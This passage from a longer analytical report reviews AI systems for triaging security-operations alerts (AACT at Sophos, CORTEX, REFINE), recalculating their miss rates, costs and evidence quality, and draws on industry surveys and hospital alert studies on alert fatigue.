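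*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the Sophos program. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) and *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) report tests of AI agents on recorded alerts from working security centres. None of these systems compares the value of a review with its cost.

| | AACT | CORTEX | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Six months of live use | Recorded alerts | Recorded alerts |
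| An alert goes to a person if | Its score is above a line set by an acceptable miss rate | Any of several checks finds a problem | Written rules that missed no past threat say so |
| Alerts shown | Reported | Can be estimated | Can be estimated |
| Analyst hours | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Threats missed | Reported | Can be estimated | Reported |
| Fatigue | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

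### Six months at Sophos

Sophos monitors the networks of many client companies. Its analysts either add an alert to an investigation, which goes to the client with advice, or close it as harmless. AACT uses their past decisions on similar alerts to predict which they will do. Alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour, or if they come from the same client and involve the same user or machine.

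AACT's most important inputs are the shares of similar alerts that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month. A standard classifier uses these and a few other facts to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate a new alert. AACT closes alerts whose probability is below a threshold and ranks the rest for analysts to review. The shares update within five minutes, so if an analyst marks an account as compromised, the account's next alert gets a higher score without anyone retraining the model.

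AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in the six months, so it closed about 1.9 million. Turcotte and colleagues estimated its false-negative rate at 1.36%. Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, in a process much like the audits described earlier. The sample represented rare and common kinds of alert equally, so the results have to be weighted by how often each kind occurs.

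A false-negative rate is normally the share of the alerts worth investigating that the system closed. In a six-month data set from Sophos, analysts investigated 161,886 of 1,202,868 alerts, or 13%. If the same share applies to the 3.1 million alerts, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 of them, or 220 a week across all clients. Turcotte and colleagues say that each client had fewer than one wrongly closed alert a week.

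AACT missed far fewer attacks than individual alerts. Investigations in the data set contain more than five alerts each on average, so wrongly closing one alert seldom hides the whole event. In all but two cases, the event behind a wrongly closed alert also raised other alerts that AACT passed on to analysts. Both exceptions happened because analysts had mislabelled alerts.

Two missed events came to light, but there could be more. The estimate also treats the analysts' decisions as correct. If analysts routinely dismiss some kind of real attack, AACT learns to close those alerts, and the same analysts would count the closures as correct in an audit.

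The threshold depends on how many misses Sophos will accept, which implicitly puts a price on each miss. If each closed alert saves $12 of analyst time, the wage cost used earlier, AACT saves about $4,000 for each alert it wrongly closes. This is worthwhile only if the average wrongly closed alert does less than $4,000 of harm. Raising the threshold slightly would save less than $4,000 per additional miss, because the newly closed alerts would be riskier than those already closed. A value-of-information trigger would make this comparison explicit.

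Turcotte and colleagues give no figure for the hours saved. If each of the 1.9 million closed alerts had taken an analyst one minute, the total would be about 31,500 hours, the work of 30 full-time analysts over the six months. The true saving could be smaller if analysts used to close obvious false alarms in batches. The researchers report that measures such as the time to notify a client fell noticeably, but they don't say by how much.

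It also lists "significantly reducing alert fatigue" among its contributions but doesn't measure fatigue. It relies on an assumption about fatigue to defend its miss rate of 1.36%, which experts at Sophos considered acceptable because people mislabel more alerts when they have more to judge. The paper doesn't test this assumption, which is close to step 4 of the case for a trigger.

There is some indirect reason to expect that AACT improves analysts' judgement. In the six-month data set, AACT had already closed 728,834 alerts, and analysts investigated 34% of the rest, compared with 13% of all alerts. Analysts should miss fewer attacks when more of the alerts they see are worth investigating, as in the experiments on rare targets. Unlike a value-of-information trigger, AACT never removes the most suspicious alerts from the queue.

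### CORTEX: better verdicts, but many misses

CORTEX divides an investigation among several AI agents. The first selects which of seven procedures apply to the alert. Other agents carry these out by searching logs and user records, and a final agent combines their findings into a report. The procedure for impossible travel escalates an alert if the logins were more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have made the trip in time.

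CORTEX escalates an alert if any procedure finds a reason to. This rule catches more attacks but adds false alarms. Three procedures that each wrongly escalated 5% of harmless alerts would together escalate about 14% of them, if their mistakes were independent. CORTEX is less cautious when it has too little evidence, because it labels the alert "undetermined" and counts that label as a reason not to act.

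Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single language model, with and without access to the same search tools. Their data set contains several thousand investigations from working security centres. The main results leave out the share of real threats that each system missed, but the other scores determine it. F1 for a class is

2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + false positives + false negatives).

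CORTEX scored 0.78 on alerts that needed action and 0.86 on the others, with a false-positive rate of 14.2%. These three numbers are consistent only with a miss rate of about 22%. The other two miss rates in the table come from the same calculation.

| System | Harmless alerts escalated | Real threats missed (calculated) | Time per alert | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 29.8% | 35% | 28 seconds | 2,100 |
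| One model with tools | 24.9% | 31% | 45 seconds | 4,152 |
| CORTEX | 14.2% | 22% | 152 seconds | 23,600 |

CORTEX misses fewer threats and raises fewer false alarms than the single model with tools, but uses almost six times as many tokens. It still misses more than a fifth of the threats, which is a lot for a system that decides which alerts people see.

Applied to the earlier queue of 1,000 alerts, these error rates show how a lighter load can come with a higher loss. CORTEX would pass on about 155 alerts, far fewer than the 380 that the value rule selects. But it would dismiss about four of the 20 real attacks. With the worked example's losses and analyst, the expected loss would be about $65,000, against $40,000 under the value rule, even before counting the price of running CORTEX. (About 39% of the alerts in Wei and colleagues' test needed action, so the error rates might be different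 in a queue where only 2% do.)

In the test, CORTEX ran the full investigation on every alert. A controller could instead start with the single model, which takes less than a third of the time, and call the other agents only when they were worth running.

### REFINE: no missed threats, on past data

REFINE, developed mainly at the Chinese technology company Baidu, uses a stricter rule than AACT. It looks for the most accurate way to sort alerts among those that miss no threats at all. A language model makes the decisions by following a document of written rules, which REFINE improves like this:

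1. A language model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and writes a first set of rules.
2. REFINE picks five alerts, giving priority to missed threats and then to false alarms.
3. The model revises the rules up to three times to correct those mistakes.
4. If a revision catches every threat among the five, REFINE tests it on all 100.
5. At the end, REFINE keeps the most accurate version that missed none of the threats in the 100 alerts. If there is no such version, people continue to review everything.

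In effect, this rule assigns an infinite loss to a missed threat. A controller that applied the rule strictly could never close an alert, because the probability of an attack is never exactly zero. REFINE can close alerts only because it checks for misses in a limited sample.

Chen and colleagues tested the final rules on later alerts from one company, using 150 alerts of each of four types. The figures are averages over three runs, and the share of harmless alerts closed is calculated from the published accuracy.

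| Kind of alert | Real threats in the test | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 0 | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | About 12 | 76% |
| Password theft | 19 | 0 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0 | 98% |

For suspicious programs, rules that had previously missed no threats missed 19% of later ones. Two rival methods designed only for accuracy missed 42% and 51%.

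Results showing zero missed threats are also weaker evidence than they look. If REFINE missed none of 66 threats, its true miss rate could be as high as 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 19 threats it could be as high as 15%, and with five, 45%. Running the method three times on the same alerts doesn't add any threats to the test.

The zero-miss rule reduces the number of alerts REFINE can close. For phishing, a rival method called ACE closed 62% of harmless alerts, almost twice as many as REFINE, but missed about ten of the 66 threats. If a review costs $40, ACE would be the better choice only if a missed threat cost less than about $130. A value-of-information trigger would therefore favor REFINE at any plausible cost of a phishing attack. For password theft, the break-even point is higher, at about $1,100 per missed threat, but the zero-miss rule leads to the same choice in both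 cases.

The results for password theft also show that a reduction in load can disappear quickly. The rules were 91% accurate on the original 100 alerts but only 54% accurate on the later ones. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the first set, such as new security software and applications for newly hired staff. REFINE recognised 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones.

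Chen and colleagues propose auditing a sample of closed alerts and rewriting the rules whenever the audit finds a missed threat or accuracy falls significantly, but they did not test this in live use. REFINE's labels are the analysts' ordinary decisions, so it learns the company's habits, including any mistakes.

### How much evidence comes from working centres

AACT's live trial is unusual. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of AI for handling security alerts and found that only nine used real alert data from a security centre or a system in operation. Another 65 used public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and the other 13 had more limited evidence, such as small synthetic data sets or simplified simulations.

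| Task | Studies | With real centre data or live use |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out false alarms | 11 | 5 |
| Ranking alerts and assigning them to people | 26 | 2 |
| Linking alerts from the same attack | 30 | 0 |
| Assisting analysts with language models | 20 | 2 |

A value-of-information trigger belongs mainly in the second row, where just two of 26 studies have such evidence. (The survey discusses AACT but leaves it out of the 87 because of the search cut-off date.)

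Six of the nine are peer-reviewed tests of a system, two are company trials or unreviewed studies, and one measures alerts without changing how anyone handles them. Four of the nine share authors with the survey, although other team members graded those. Ndichu and colleagues also warn that researchers seldom publish failures, and that 79 of the studies tested a system in only one environment.

Public data can make a system look much more effective than it would be in real use. AACT removed 95% of the queue on alerts from simulated networks, compared with 61% at Sophos. Turcotte and colleagues explain that the simulated alerts are raw and repetitive, whereas Sophos removes duplicates and applies filtering rules before alerts reach AACT. A very simple rule, based only on how often each kind of alert has been malicious, did nearly as well on the simulated data. It removed the same share of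 alerts and missed 12.4% of malicious ones, compared with 9% for AACT.

The result can also depend on how undecided alerts are treated. Turcotte and colleagues ran the same test on DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of alerts so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. In its original evaluation, DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by more than 90%. In the AACT comparison, it appeared to miss a third of malicious alerts, but it had left most of those undecided. Excluding undecided alerts, it missed about 7%. Three quarters of the undecided alerts were malicious, so sending them to people would be much safer than closing them.

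*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) argues that automated triage has not yet reliably reduced missed attacks and needless escalations at the same time. CORTEX reduced both in its own test, but not enough for a security operations centre to run it safely without supervision. The 2026 paper also introduces a benchmark in which an AI system starts from one alert and searches a live log database for evidence, as an analyst would.

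Analysts may make little use of an AI tool when it is optional. In one study from a working centre, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. They mostly wanted help understanding commands or writing text. At that rate, the effect on their hours must have been small. Ndichu and colleagues note that these figures don't show whether the analysts' investigations improved.

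### Did analysts get their time back?

Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring whether AI speeds up an investigation by dividing the time it takes without AI by the time it takes with AI. The time with AI is the total spent waiting for the AI, checking its answer, switching between tools, and finishing the remaining work.

Suppose an analyst working alone takes 12 minutes to investigate an alert. With CORTEX, the wait is about two and a half minutes. If checking takes three minutes, switching takes one and the remaining work takes four, the investigation takes ten and a half minutes in total, which is 1.14 times as fast. But the analyst can do something else during the wait, and spends only eight minutes on the alert. The speedup therefore understates the labour saved here, and a centre should record delay and working time separately.

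Industry surveys give a rough idea of how alert loads have changed across many centres. Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat-detection software, surveyed 1,450 security staff and managers. According to the technology news site Techzine, they reported an average of 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024. They left 63% unaddressed. The Identity Theft Resource Center puts the figure from the previous survey at 62%. BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* covers an earlier survey of more than 2,000 analysts.

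| Vectra survey | Alerts per day | Unaddressed | Handled per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey | 4,484 | 67% | About 1,480 |
| 2024 | 3,832 | 62% | About 1,460 |
| 2025 | 2,992 | 63% | About 1,110 |

By 2025, the number of alerts teams handled had fallen by about a quarter from 1,460 a day, a slightly larger percentage drop than in the number that arrived. If teams had still handled 1,460 a day, only about half of the alerts in 2025 would have gone unaddressed. Better filtering may have removed the alerts that were quick to handle and left the slow ones. Teams may also have moved analysts to other work, or become more willing to ignore alerts they considered unimportant. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, and the difference may simply come from asking different people.

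The reported hours also don't show whether the time spent on alerts has risen or fallen. Techzine reports that security teams still spend an average of two and a half hours a day sorting alerts, and that 41% spend more than three. The 2024 survey found that 81% of staff spent more than two hours a day on alerts, but an average can't be compared with a share above two hours.

Respondents gave mixed answers about AI. Two thirds said that AI tools helped them identify threats, and on average AI handled 17% of their workload. But 51% said that security tools in general added to their work, and 56% lost hours each week switching between them. Vectra AI says that teams feel better staffed, but that AI has not yet measurably improved visibility, response speed or confidence. Vectra sells AI tools, so it has little reason to understate their benefits, though it does have a reason to describe the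 problem as unsolved. The figures are respondents' own estimates rather than measurements of their work.

### Filling the time with new alerts

A centre may use a filter to examine more alerts. If a program closes 61% of alerts, the centre could receive about two and a half times as many and still show its analysts the same number. It could switch on more sensitive detectors, or a company like Sophos could take on more clients, which may be good for security and business but wouldn't reduce the analysts' load. Turcotte and colleagues say that making analysts more efficient is crucial for companies that want to expand to more clients while keeping them secure.

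The 61% is the share of incoming alerts that AACT closed. Turcotte and colleagues don't report whether the number of clients, detectors or analysts changed during the trial, so we can't infer from that figure how many alerts each analyst handled before and after.

A value-of-information trigger with a fixed number of analyst hours would fill those hours automatically. With 40 analyst hours for the earlier 1,000-alert queue, it would select the 80 alerts at 10% and 120 of those at 1%. If an AI agent took over the 80 alerts at 10%, the trigger would replace them with 80 more of the alerts at 1%, which are still worth reviewing.

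The analysts work the same 40 hours, and the centre catches more attacks. But the share of real attacks in their queue falls from 4.6% to 1%, so each attack is probably easier to miss. To use the saving to give the analysts more rest, the centre would have to reduce their hours on alerts or put a higher value on their time.

### What hospital alerts add

Hospital and clinic record systems can log whether a clinician accepted or overrode each alert, much as a security centre records its analysts' verdicts. These records don't measure fatigue directly, but they can show whether people respond differently when they get fewer alerts.

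Showing fewer reminders could increase the number that clinicians accept, if the 30% drop in acceptance that Ancker and colleagues found for each additional reminder is causal and holds over a wide range. Suppose clinicians accept 60% of reminders when there is one per visit. With three per visit, they would accept 29%, or about 0.9 reminders per visit. With six, they would accept 10%, or about 0.6 per visit. Clinicians would therefore accept more reminders if the number shown were cut from six to three, even if the reminders were no more accurate.

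That is only an extrapolation, so it can't replace a trial in which researchers remove alerts. Even in such a trial, comparing overall acceptance rates before and after the cut can mislead. Suppose clinicians accept 20 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital switches off 60 that everyone ignores. The acceptance rate rises from 20% to 50%, even if clinicians treat every remaining alert as before. To find a change in behaviour, researchers would have to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the cut, preferably with a control group that still receives every alert.

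The same caution applies to the Sophos figures. Analysts investigated a much larger share of the alerts that AACT left in the queue, but they would have done so even if their judgement had not changed. A company like Sophos could learn more by introducing a filter to one team at a time and comparing the teams' accuracy on kinds of alert that the filter never closes.

None of the field studies covered here gave working analysts an explicit value-of-information trigger and measured their fatigue. The closest is probably a 2024 study by Ghadermazi and colleagues, which combines machine learning with an optimisation method for managing alerts. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues count it among the nine studies with real data and list its result as improved queue efficiency.
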